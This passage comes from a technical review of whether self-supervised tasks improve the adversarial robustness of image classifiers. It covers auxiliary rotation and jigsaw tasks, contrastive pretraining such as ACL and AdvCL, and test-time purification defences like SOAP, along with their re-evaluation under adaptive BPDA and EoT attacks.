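| None | 74.49 | 39.09 | 27.01 |
| Jigsaw | 43.99 | 32.95 | 29.63 |
| Rotation | 56.51 | 36.13 | 13.82 |
| Animal or vehicle | 73.70 | 48.38 | 32.54 |
| Animal or vehicle + rotation | not given | 56.21 | not given |
| Animal or vehicle + jigsaw | not given | 16.13 | not given |
| All three | not given | 28.24 | not given |

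Rotation alone lowered robust accuracy under PGD by 3.0 points, but it added 7.8 points to the network that already had the animal-or-vehicle task. Adding the jigsaw task to the same network removed 32 points. None of the proposed explanations predicts such large changes, and the preprint does not report variation between runs for the networks with several auxiliary tasks. The 56.21% result needs to be replicated before any part of it can be attributed to rotation.

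The AutoAttack scores are also questionable. The jigsaw network scored 29.63% under AutoAttack but 23.00% under Auto-PGD. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, so accuracy shouldn't be higher under AutoAttack if both attacks ran on the same images with the same settings. Even if the scores are correct, they favour the animal-or-vehicle task only on the smaller network. On a Wide Residual Network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.29% without an auxiliary task and 34.44% with the animal-or-vehicle task.

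Ghamizi and colleagues also state that GAT outperforms eight other methods, but several of the baselines look wrong. They list TRADES at 60.73% clean and 42.76% robust accuracy, far below its published results, though those come from a larger network. Their figures for the 2019 method of Hendrycks and colleagues, 75.20% clean and 36.50% robust, are identical to those given elsewhere in the preprint for the animal-or-vehicle task with an attack on both losses, so this entry is probably not a test of rotation prediction.

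### What the GAT ablations attribute to the task

The GAT experiments that remove one component at a time mostly use the animal-or-vehicle task. They suggest that the weighting matters more than the task.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD, ten steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary task | 74.49 | 39.09 |
| Auxiliary task, equal weights | 83.00 | 32.16 |
| Auxiliary task, automatic weights, no penalty | 83.47 | 44.34 |
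| Full GAT | 73.70 | 48.38 |

With equal weights, adding the task lowered robust accuracy by 6.9 points. Automatic weighting without the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy 5.3 points above the baseline and clean accuracy 9.0 points above it. Adding the penalty raised robust accuracy by another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 9.8 points, a poor trade-off by the standards of TRADES. For most purposes, the version without the penalty would be the better choice.

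Automatic weighting also rebalances the classification losses on clean and attacked images, which doesn't require an auxiliary task. The baseline is ordinary adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the auxiliary task from that of better weighting. A single-task network with automatic weighting would be the right control.

For rotation, a different weighting rule, PCGrad, worked better. It removes the conflicting parts of the tasks' gradients. Robust accuracy was 41.59%, 2.5 points above the baseline, but clean accuracy fell 18 points to 56.38%.

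Much of that loss probably comes from making the classifier recognise rotated images. Ghamizi and colleagues also tried tasks that leave the image unaltered, and two of these did better on both clean and robust accuracy. Predicting a histogram of oriented gradients, which summarises the edge directions in each part of an image, gave 83.39% clean and 44.59% robust accuracy. Reconstructing the image gave 85.11% and 42.23%. Both tasks are attractive alternatives to rotation because they get their labels from the image alone and don't need a separate copy of each batch.

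The only evidence so far for these two tasks is accuracy under ten-step PGD. On ROBIN, a second image collection, the histogram task raised robust accuracy from 56.78% to 94.93%, which is 3.7 points below its clean accuracy. A jump that large suggests gradient masking, so the networks need testing with AutoAttack. Tasks that leave the image unaltered can also fail, as depth estimation did on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was only 0.5%.

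### Why a second task might help

Regularisation is the best-supported explanation for the larger gains. It predicts that many different tasks should work, which fits the similar results for rotation and jigsaw puzzles. It also predicts the most benefit where the baseline overfits, as Stutz and colleagues found.

But regularisation alone can't explain why the task has to use attacked images. In experiments by Kucer and colleagues, using a clean rotated copy improved clean accuracy, as a good regulariser should, but lowered robust accuracy at the perturbation budget used in training. The extra task seems to help the network generalise on the kind of image the task uses.

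If a second task helped only through regularisation, it should help most when training images are scarce. Ghamizi and colleagues report that, with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, adding the rotation task through GAT raised robust accuracy from 12.46% to 39.20% under PGD but lowered it from 14.27% to 11.56% under AutoAttack. The gain under PGD is therefore probably an artefact of the weaker attack.

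The idea that rotation prediction teaches the network to rely on shape has less support. Rotation prediction and jigsaw puzzles both require some knowledge of how an object's parts fit together, so their similar results are compatible with this idea. But image reconstruction also improved accuracy under PGD, and it requires the network to retain colour and texture. None of these experiments measured whether adding a second task makes an adversarially trained network rely more on shape. One could test this directly by showing such networks images with conflicting shape and texture, as Geirhos and colleagues did with ordinary classifiers.

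Self-supervised features may be more robust for other reasons. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Cagatan, 2025) found that self-supervised networks generally resisted attacks on ImageNet better than a supervised one, but the difference narrowed considerably when the whole network was fine-tuned for a new task. Joint training might preserve more of this advantage because the pretext loss stays active throughout, though the study did not test that.

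Kucer and colleagues favour a third explanation, that attacking both losses exposes the network to a wider set of attacks. They compare this to ensemble adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks computed on several models. Wider exposure could explain most of the small gain in their ten-run averages, but not the much larger gain of Hendrycks and colleagues, who got similar results without attacking the rotation head.

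Even the small gain may come from the extra attacked images, since adding an attacked copy doubles their number in each batch regardless of the second task. The design in which Kucer and colleagues attack the copy through the classification loss alone partly controls for this, and it barely changed robust accuracy. A cleaner control would add a second attacked copy of the upright images with their class labels and no pretext task. If a network trained this way matched the rotation network, the extra attacked images would be enough to explain the gain.

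## Pretraining on a pretext task before adversarial training

A researcher can train a network on the pretext task first (pretraining) and on the class labels afterwards (fine-tuning), rather than on both together. Fine-tuning then starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones. In *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Chen, Liu and colleagues tried adversarial training in each stage alone and in both, to find out where it is needed.

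### Every combination of pretraining and fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks and three pretext tasks: rotation, jigsaw puzzles and Selfie's missing-patch task. They initialized the first three blocks of the network with pretrained weights and the rest with random values. Pretraining and adversarial training used the same CIFAR-10 training images, so any gain in these experiments required no extra data.

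Standard pretraining uses clean images, while adversarial pretraining uses PGD to alter each image to raise the pretext loss, which needs no class labels. Fine-tuning can also use clean or attacked images, and it can update the whole network or keep the pretrained blocks frozen. The table gives the results for rotation, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-20 at 8/255. The last column gives the fine-tuning epoch that produced the reported network.

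| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard, whole network | 94.24 | 0.00 | 92 |
| Standard | Standard, whole network | 95.45 | 0.00 | 92 |
| Adversarial | Standard, whole network | 94.79 | 0.00 | 92 |
| Adversarial | Standard, blocks frozen | 86.83 | 18.22 | 99 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, blocks frozen | 82.32 | 45.10 | 47 |
| None | Adversarial, whole network | 84.72 | 47.22 | 99 |
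| Standard | Adversarial, whole network | 86.66 | 50.95 | 45 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, whole network | 85.66 | 50.40 | 46 |

Standard fine-tuning of the whole network left 0% robust accuracy regardless of the pretraining, and the same happened with Selfie and the jigsaw task. The pretext task therefore can't replace adversarial training on the labels. This isn't surprising, because a loss computed only on clean images doesn't penalize the network for losing the robust features it started with.

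Freezing the pretrained blocks preserves a little of the robustness: 18.22% for rotation, 6.30% for Selfie and 2.68% for jigsaw. Robustness is much higher when the layers on top are trained on attacked images, reaching 45.10% for rotation, only 2.1 points below a network trained adversarially on labels from start to finish. So the features learned without labels contain useful robustness, at least for rotation, but a classifier has to be trained on attacked images to make use of it.

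Standard rotation pretraining raises clean accuracy by 1.9 points and robust accuracy by 3.7 points when the whole network trains adversarially in the second stage. Joint training with rotation, by contrast, slightly lowered clean accuracy in most experiments.

### Clean, attacked and noisy pretraining images

The attacks in the pretraining stage seem to have contributed nothing to that gain. Chen and colleagues also tried pretraining on images with random noise. These are the robust accuracies after adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, in per cent:

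| Pretraining images | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 | 50.77 |
| Attacked | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 | 50.35 |
| Noisy | 50.23 | 51.25 | 50.94 | 50.81 |

All nine pretrained networks score higher than the network without pretraining (47.22%), and they are less than two points apart. Chen and colleagues credit adversarial pretraining with speeding up fine-tuning, but clean rotation pretraining sped it up just as much. Since a ten-step attack makes each pretraining step take about eleven times as much computation, clean images are the better choice for pretraining on this evidence.

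The epochs in the first table suggest that the gain may also come from the network without pretraining overfitting to the attacked training images. Chen and colleagues kept the version of each network with the highest clean accuracy on held-out images, which was from epoch 99 for the network without pretraining and around epoch 46 for the pretrained networks.

A later comparison supports this suspicion. In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks with TRADES and used early stopping, keeping the version with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Adversarial Selfie pretraining raised robust accuracy from 49.36% to 49.83%, a gain of 0.5 points, compared with the 3.8 points Chen and colleagues found for the same task. The two studies also used different networks and training losses, so early stopping may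 not explain the whole difference.

Pretraining on more unlabelled images, which are easy to collect, may modestly improve robustness. When Chen and colleagues increased the pretraining set from 30,000 to 150,000 images, robust accuracy rose by about one percentage point, from 49.64% to 50.61%, and clean accuracy stayed about the same.

### Joint training and the three-model ensemble

Chen and colleagues compared their adversarially pretrained rotation network with a network trained jointly, following Hendrycks and colleagues. The pretrained network was 1.97 points better on clean images and 0.74 points worse under PGD. It was 1.03 to 6.53 points better under all 12 attacks that were not used to train either network. A network that starts two points ahead on clean images will tend to stay ahead under mild attacks, so the smaller gains may mean little, but the larger ones are harder to dismiss.

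The three pretext tasks also produced networks with partly different weaknesses. PGD images computed against the Selfie network fooled that network 49% of the time but fooled each of the other two only 39% of the time, and not always on the same images. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged the predictions of all three fine-tuned networks. This ensemble reached 86.04% clean accuracy and 54.64% robust accuracy, the latter 3.6 points higher than the best single network, but it needs three times the computation per prediction. Averaging several networks often helps by itself, so the fair comparison would be with an ensemble of three ordinary adversarially trained networks.

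On the RobustBench leaderboard, the ensemble has 51.56% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the same clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 3.1 points lower than under PGD-20. The drop is about the same for ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, so there is no sign of unusual gradient masking. But the ensemble is 1.5 points less robust than the single TRADES network from 2019. It ranked 22nd in an early RobustBench table from around the end of 2020, and 71st of 99 by April 2026.

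Chen and colleagues also pretrained one network on all three tasks together. They added a term meant to make the tasks' input gradients point in unrelated directions, broadly in line with the theory of Mao and colleagues. After fine-tuning, the network had 83.00% clean accuracy and 52.22% robust accuracy. Compared with Selfie pretraining alone, robust accuracy was 1.2 points higher and clean accuracy was 3.0 points lower.

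### Pretraining followed by joint training

If pretraining and joint training both help, pretraining first and then training jointly might help more. Kucer and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting from random weights or from networks that had learned the pretext task under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. They used the joint design with a separate rotated copy and an attack on both losses. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255, in per cent.

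| Pretraining | Adversarial training alone | Adversarial training with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29 / 44.01 | 84.61 / 48.11 |
| Under ℓ2 attacks | 84.67 / 45.91 | 83.78 / 47.37 |
| Under ℓ∞ attacks | 85.37 / 43.70 | 84.08 / 47.16 |

Pretraining did not help when adversarial training already included the rotation task. Both pretrained networks did slightly worse than the one that started from random weights, but the differences were small enough to be chance variation between single runs.

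Kucer and colleagues report a benefit for adversarial training alone, but only with ℓ2 pretraining, which raised the score by 1.9 points, from 44.01% to 45.91%. Even this gain is doubtful, because the same method without pretraining averaged 46.00% over ten runs, about the same as the pretrained network.

### How adversarial contrastive learning works

From 2020 onwards, researchers largely replaced rotation and jigsaw puzzles with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image. The standard method, SimCLR, crops and recolours each image at random to make two views. The network turns each view into a feature vector, and the loss is low when the two vectors of one image are similar to each other and unlike those of other images:

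ℓ(z₁, z₂) = −log [ exp(sim(z₁, z₂)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z₁, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here z₁ and z₂ are the vectors of the two views, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The sum runs over the vectors of all views in the batch except z₁. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones.

This loss suits adversarial training because an attack is one more way of altering an image without changing its content. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, and Jiang and colleagues developed adversarial versions in the same year. The method of Jiang and colleagues, called ACL, treats each batch of 512 images as follows:

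1. Make two random views of each image.
2. Run five PGD steps on both views to raise the contrastive loss, which drives their feature vectors apart.
3. Compute the contrastive loss for the two clean views, and again for the two attacked views.
4. Add the two losses with equal weight and update the network.

The network uses the same weights for clean and attacked views, except that each kind of view has its own batch normalisation layers.

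An invented example with a batch of four views and a temperature of 0.5 shows how the attack raises the loss. One view of a horse has a similarity of 0.8 to the other view of the same horse, and similarities of 0.2 and 0.0 to two views of a truck. The network assigns a probability of 0.67 to the correct match, and the loss is 0.41. If the attack lowers the similarity between the horse views to 0.3 and raises the similarity to the first truck view to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.30 and the loss rises to 1.22. Training then adjusts the weights to make the attacked horse views more similar again.

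Pretraining runs for 1,000 epochs. Jiang and colleagues then keep the shared layers with the normalisation set for attacked images, add an output layer for the classes, and fine-tune everything with TRADES for 25 epochs. They compared several ways of forming the pairs, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Pairs in pretraining | Clean (%) | Robust under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 79.90 | 49.36 |
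| Two clean views | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| Two attacked views | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| One attacked and one clean view | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| Clean pair plus attacked pair (ACL) | 82.19 | 52.82 |

ACL raised clean accuracy by 2.3 points and robust accuracy by 3.5. Unlike in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, using attacks during pretraining made a difference, since clean contrastive pretraining raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. The separate normalisation layers had an even larger effect. With a single set, ACL fell to 73.15% clean and 40.10% robust accuracy, far worse than with no pretraining. Xie and Yuille found the same problem when they mixed clean and attacked images in ordinary adversarial training.

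The gain was smaller on a larger network. On WRN-34-10, ACL raised the accuracy of TRADES from 84.33% to 85.12% on clean images and from 55.46% to 56.72% under PGD.

ACL also requires a lot of computation. Five attack steps on two views, plus the update on four, take 14 forward and backward passes per image in each epoch, or 14,000 over all of pretraining. A hundred epochs of ordinary adversarial training with ten PGD steps take 1,100. Fine-tuning is quick: robust accuracy reaches 47.38% after one epoch, a level that a randomly initialised network needed 74 more epochs to reach. But the time saved in fine-tuning exceeds the time spent on pretraining only if people reuse the pretrained network many times.

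### Training with very few labels

The advantage of contrastive pretraining is clearest when most images have no labels. Jiang and colleagues pretrained a network on all the CIFAR-10 training images, then trained it on the few labelled ones and used it to guess labels for the others. They then went back to the pretrained weights and trained adversarially on all the images, treating the guesses as labels.

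| Pretraining | 10% of labels: clean / robust (%) | 1% of labels: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.79 / 50.43 | 41.88 / 30.46 |
| Selfie | 72.16 / 50.37 | 53.54 / 37.75 |
| ACL | 76.66 / 51.09 | 75.66 / 50.67 |

With 1% of the labels (500 images), ACL added 20 points of robust accuracy and 34 points of clean accuracy. The gain seems to come from its more accurate guessed labels, which were right for 86.73% of the training images, compared with 37.67% without pretraining and 46.75% with Selfie. Robust accuracy was measured only with PGD, but a weak attack is unlikely to explain such a large gain, especially since clean accuracy rose even more.

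### Contrastive pretraining under AutoAttack

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, wanted the pretraining alone to supply the robustness, so that anyone could add a linear output layer and train only that layer on clean images. Their method, AdvCL, makes three changes to adversarial contrastive learning:

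- PGD attacks the original image instead of a cropped and recoloured view, because an attacker at test time will alter the whole image.
- A fourth view contains only the image's fine detail, which they extract with a Fourier transform.
- The network also learns, under attack, to predict which cluster an image belongs to. The clusters come from grouping the features of another pretrained network, so they act as substitutes for class labels.

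The clusters address a weakness of the contrastive loss, which pushes apart the features of any two different images, even if both show horses. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) links this separation of same-class images to lower robustness, and reports that subsequent adversarial training with real labels improved robustness considerably.

Fan and colleagues tested five kinds of pretraining with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. RoCL is Kim and colleagues' method, and the pretext-task row is the network Chen and colleagues pretrained on three tasks together. All figures are percentages.

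| Pretraining | Linear layer: PGD-20 | Linear layer: AutoAttack | Full adversarial: clean | Full adversarial: PGD-20 | Full adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 44.40 | 42.22 | 79.86 | 49.89 | 46.19 |
| Three pretext tasks | 18.22 | 16.07 | 81.19 | 51.52 | 48.13 |
| RoCL | 39.54 | 28.38 | 81.01 | 51.35 | 47.88 |
| ACL | 42.87 | 39.13 | 82.19 | 52.82 | 49.27 |
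| AdvCL | 50.45 | 42.57 | 83.62 | 52.77 | 49.77 |

With only a linear layer on top, AdvCL beat the supervised network by 6.1 points under PGD but by only 0.4 points under AutoAttack. PGD had overstated robust accuracy by 7.9 points for AdvCL and 2.2 for the supervised network. RoCL's robust accuracy fell by 11 points from PGD to AutoAttack, so it was not comparable to supervised adversarial training in this setting, contrary to the claim of Kim and colleagues.

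Fan and colleagues checked for gradient masking by varying PGD's budget and number of steps, and AdvCL stayed ahead at every setting. Croce and Hein showed that such a check can miss a failure of the attack's loss function. The ablations of AdvCL are also hard to interpret for this reason. Attacking the original image had by far the largest effect of any component, raising accuracy under PGD from 43.51% to 50.19%, but some of this gain may be robustness only against PGD.

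The results with full adversarial fine-tuning are much better evidence. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rises by 3.6 points for AdvCL, 3.1 for ACL and 1.9 for the three pretext tasks, and clean accuracy rises in every case. So pretraining can improve a classifier that is later adversarially trained on labels. ACL and AdvCL produced larger gains than the older pretext tasks, but RoCL, which is also contrastive, did slightly worse than those tasks.

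The advantage carries over only partly to other datasets. When Fan and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on STL-10, AdvCL scored 34.70% under AutoAttack, compared with 33.10% for supervised pretraining and 32.50% for ACL.

AdvCL also used outside data, since the network that supplied its clusters was trained on ImageNet. This probably made little difference, because accuracy under PGD was 50.45% with that network and 50.10% with one trained only on CIFAR-10 images.

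### Weakening the augmentations during training

In 2023, contrastive pretraining matched basic supervised adversarial training in accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) measured 37.62% for the earlier method ACL and about 46.2% for supervised adversarial training, and attributed the gap to ACL's random cropping and recolouring of images.

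Contrastive learning needs these strong changes because they force it to match images by content. But they also make the training images unlike the test images. A statistical measure of the distance between the two sets was six times as large as with the milder changes used in supervised training. Some crops from different classes came out identical, for example as plain white squares. The network then has to learn to resist attacks on images it will never be given in use.

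Medium-strength image changes reached only 41.79%. Luo and colleagues therefore start with strong changes and weaken them in stages until only mirroring remains, while increasing the weight of the attacked pairs in the loss. Finally, they group the images by the network's own features and briefly train it to predict the groups under attack. The network reached 46.46% under AutoAttack, with no ImageNet data and less training time than ACL.

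Training the main network without labels can thus match the simplest supervised method, though a lead of 0.2 points is too small to count as an improvement. The supervised network here was also four points more robust than the one Fan and colleagues used in their linear-layer test, and AdvCL with a linear layer would have been clearly behind it.

Contrastive learning without attacks offers no such protection. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) found that contrastive networks lost more accuracy under attack than supervised ones on both CIFAR and ImageNet. Cagatan's ImageNet results mostly show the opposite, and also show that differences between pretrained networks largely persist when only a linear layer is trained on top. This disagreement matters little for building a robust classifier, since none of these networks was adversarially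 trained.

### Masked images

Masked image modelling develops Selfie's idea of training a network to fill in missing patches of an image. It has become a common way to pretrain vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

Adding attacks to this stage is straightforward. In one experiment, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) alternates between ordinary and attacked images during pretraining. Pretraining uses no class labels, so the attack has to be based on the pretraining task.

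*MIMIR* (2023) penalizes the mutual information between the attacked image and the features the network extracts from it, which measures how much information the features contain about that image. The network still has to reconstruct the picture, so the penalty should make it discard the perturbation first. The paper reports higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, and on ImageNet the method beat the best earlier results from adversarial training. It also withstood adaptive attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works, a more demanding test than most pretext-task papers include.

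### Self-supervised pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Evaluation has improved since Chen and colleagues' paper. The RobustSSL benchmark now scores pretrained networks under AutoAttack, with separate rankings for a linear layer trained on clean images, a linear layer trained on attacked images, and full adversarial fine-tuning. AdvCL's results differed so much across these settings that a score is hard to interpret without knowing the fine-tuning method.

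Self-supervised pretraining is almost absent from RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The ensemble of Chen and colleagues is the only entry with self-supervision in its title, and ACL, AdvCL and the method of Luo and colleagues do not appear. The top entry, a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Size isn't the only difference, since a ResNet-18 with better augmentation and no extra data reaches 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy, compared with 83.62% and 49.77% for AdvCL on the same kind of network.

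For larger images and small labelled datasets, the broadest comparison is *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six datasets and tested them with AutoAttack and common image corruptions. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, provided fine-tuning was long enough. When computation was limited, adversarially pretrained networks clearly did best. Four of the 40 networks were pretrained by self-supervision on images alone, with tasks that included masked image modelling, but without adversarial examples. All five adversarially pretrained networks used human labels, so the study does not show how adversarial self-supervised pretraining would compare.

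## Using the pretext task at test time to repair attacked images

The methods so far use the pretext task only during training. A defender can also use it at test time, because pixel changes that make a network misclassify an image usually make it worse at the pretext task too. The defender can measure this without knowing the true class, since the pretext labels come from the image itself. Before classifying an image, the defender therefore alters it slightly to lower the pretext loss, hoping to undo the attack.

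In early tests, this kind of repair seemed to raise robust accuracy from almost zero to over 50% without adversarial training. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when attackers took the repair into account.

### How SOAP repairs an image

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) introduce self-supervised online adversarial purification (SOAP) in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*. They train a network jointly on class labels and a pretext task, using images with random noise instead of attacked ones, which takes much less computation than adversarial training.

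At test time the weights stay fixed, and SOAP searches for a small change δ to the image that minimises the pretext loss:

min over δ of L_pretext(x + δ), where no entry of δ exceeds the repair budget in size

Here x is the image as it arrives, attacked or not. The search is PGD in reverse:

1. Compute the gradient of the pretext loss with respect to the image.
2. Move every pixel value by four levels in the direction that lowers the loss.
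3. Return any value outside the repair budget, or outside the range 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value.
4. After five such steps, classify the result.

Suppose a pixel's red value was 120 in the original photograph and the attacker raised it to 128. If the gradient of the pretext loss is positive for that value, the first step lowers it to 124 and the second may bring it back to 120. This isn't guaranteed, because the defender doesn't have the original image and can only follow the pretext loss.

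The defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, so SOAP repeats the repair with eleven budgets and, for each image, keeps the smallest one that minimises the pretext loss.

On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues tried rotation prediction and a task called label consistency, which needs no auxiliary head. It penalises the squared distance between the class logits for two versions of the same image, one of them flipped and cropped. These are their results for ResNet-18 at 8/255, with the one-step attack (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD-20:

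| Method | Clean (%) | One-step attack (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 74.23 | 47.43 | 42.11 |
| Rotation, no repair | 73.64 | 5.77 | 0.47 |
| Rotation, with repair | 71.97 | 35.80 | 38.53 |
| Label consistency, no repair | 86.36 | 22.81 | 0.15 |
| Label consistency, with repair | 84.07 | 51.02 | 51.42 |

Label consistency with repair beats adversarial training in every column of the table, though this baseline is weak. Kucer and colleagues' ResNet-18 averaged 85.16% clean and 46.00% robust accuracy. With repair, both networks did slightly worse against one attack step than against twenty, which is a warning sign because twenty steps should do more damage.

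The reason is that the attacks targeted the network without its repair step. Shi and colleagues did also try an attacker who knows the pretext task and maximises

L_class(x, y) − β · L_pretext(x)

When β is above zero, the attacker looks for images that the network misclassifies but that already have a low pretext loss, which leaves SOAP little to repair. This attack did not lower SOAP's accuracy, and when label consistency was the pretext task, accuracy rose with β. Shi and colleagues conclude that knowing the defence gives an attacker no straightforward advantage. But they also say that the added loss term obscures the classification gradient, which suggests that SOAP's accuracy held up because the attack was weak.

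### The reverse attack

In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to other researchers' trained classifiers. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a small two-layer network on its features, using clean images and SimCLR's contrastive loss, which is low when views of the same image have similar features.

For each test image x, the defence then looks for a reverse attack r:

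min over r of L_contrastive(x + r), where no entry of r exceeds 16/255 in size

The search starts from random noise and takes 40 gradient steps, each comparing four random views of the image with views of other images. After each step, it projects the image back into the repair budget. This budget is twice the attacker's, so the repair can move a pixel value well past its original level.

The best result was for a WRN-28-10 adversarially trained with extra unlabelled images. Repair raised its accuracy from 62.30% to 64.64% under 50-step PGD, from 60.90% to 63.83% under a Carlini–Wagner attack, and from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack. The repaired network did best against AutoAttack, which is odd because that should be the strongest attack.

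Mao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence, with an objective like that of Shi and colleagues. The attacker maximises the classification loss minus λₛ times the contrastive loss. Under 50 steps of this attack, the same classifier had these accuracies:

| λₛ | Without repair (%) | With repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.30 | 64.64 |
| 1 | 65.38 | 66.72 |
| 4 | 70.60 | 70.55 |
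| 10 | 74.42 | 73.19 |

At λₛ = 4 the repair no longer helps, but the attack is eight points weaker. Mao and colleagues call this a lose-lose situation for the attacker, who does best by ignoring the defence. They therefore attacked the unrepaired classifier in their remaining experiments.

An attacker only needs the classifier to be wrong after the repair, whatever the repair does to the image. The argument wrongly assumes that the attacker has to make the repair unnecessary by keeping the contrastive loss low. Mao and colleagues considered attacking the repaired image directly but set this aside because alternating between attack and repair gives unstable gradients. Unstable gradients are a reason to look for a better attack and don't show that the defense is robust.

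They also prove that restoring the correct self-supervised signal raises an upper bound on classification accuracy, if the signal adds information about the class beyond what the attacked image contains. The theorem doesn't show that accuracy itself rises.

### Repair with several pretext tasks

Reverse attacks lower accuracy on clean images because the defender has to repair every image without knowing which ones were attacked. Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022), in *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*, attribute this drop to overfitting the repaired image to a single task. They combine the contrastive task with rotation prediction and inpainting, in which a network fills in the missing centre of a picture. Each repair step lowers the contrastive loss and either the rotation or the inpainting loss, alternating between the two.

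| Repair | Clean (%) | Robust under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 63.9 |
| Contrastive task only | 86.6 | 65.3 |
| All three tasks | 87.7 | 65.6 |

The extra tasks recovered 1.1 points of clean accuracy but added only 0.3 points of robust accuracy, less than the standard error of up to 0.4 that Lawhon and colleagues give for each figure. Compared with no repair, repair with the three tasks raised accuracy by 1.7 points under attack and lowered it by 2.0 points on clean images. This is a worse trade-off than raising β from 1 to 2 in TRADES, and each repair step requires two gradient computations.

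Even the 1.7 points depend on the attacker ignoring the repair. Lawhon and colleagues used ordinary PGD after finding, as Mao and colleagues had, that their defence-aware attack did no better.

### Attacking through the repair step

To attack the whole defence, the attacker needs to know how changing the incoming image affects the classification loss after the repair. This can be hard to compute because the repair may include operations without a useful gradient, such as taking signs or choosing among several budgets. Each repair step also takes the previous step's output as input, as in a very deep network, so gradients passed back through all the steps can vanish or explode.

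Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already developed ways around both problems in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Their main tool is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces the difficult part with a simpler function when computing the gradient. A repair g changes an image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest replacement is to treat it as if it did nothing:

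∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the repaired image g(x)

For example, suppose a red value was 120 in the original photograph and the attack has so far raised it to 126. The repair lowers it to 118, and the attacker computes the classification gradient on this repaired image. If the gradient is positive, the attacker raises the value in the *attacked* image from 126 to 128, then runs the repair again. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter less over many steps, and the attack targets the image the classifier actually receives.

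Randomness needs a different remedy. The reverse attack uses random starting noise and random crops, so the same image gives a different gradient on each run. Athalye and colleagues use expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many runs:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

Here t is one random version of the processing and E is the average over all versions. If four runs give gradients of +0.004, −0.001, +0.003 and −0.002 for one pixel value, the average is +0.001 and the attacker should raise the value. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so an attacker using just one of these runs would move the value the wrong way half the time.

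### The adaptive re-evaluation

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, applied these methods to nine defences that optimise something at test time. The reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine. Five were built on adversarially trained classifiers, and none of those five improved on the same classifier without the test-time step.

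The table shows SOAP, the reverse attack and three related defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AID-Purifier alters an image until a second network no longer classifies it as attacked. The anti-adversary defence alters it to increase the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Adaptive denoising purification (ADP) adds noise and then removes it with a generative model. The last column shows the time needed to classify an image relative to the static model.

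| Defence | Reported (%) | Re-evaluated (%) | Static model (%) | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Reverse attack | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| ADP | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Croce and colleagues tested SOAP with the label-consistency network and first confirmed that it performed as published, with 54.5% robust accuracy under the original one-step attack. They then ran APGD, the adjustable-step version of PGD, for 1,000 steps with BPDA. They averaged the gradients at the images produced during the repair, rather than using only the gradient at the final image, so that the attack pushed every stage of the repair towards a wrong answer. This reduced robust accuracy to 3.7%.

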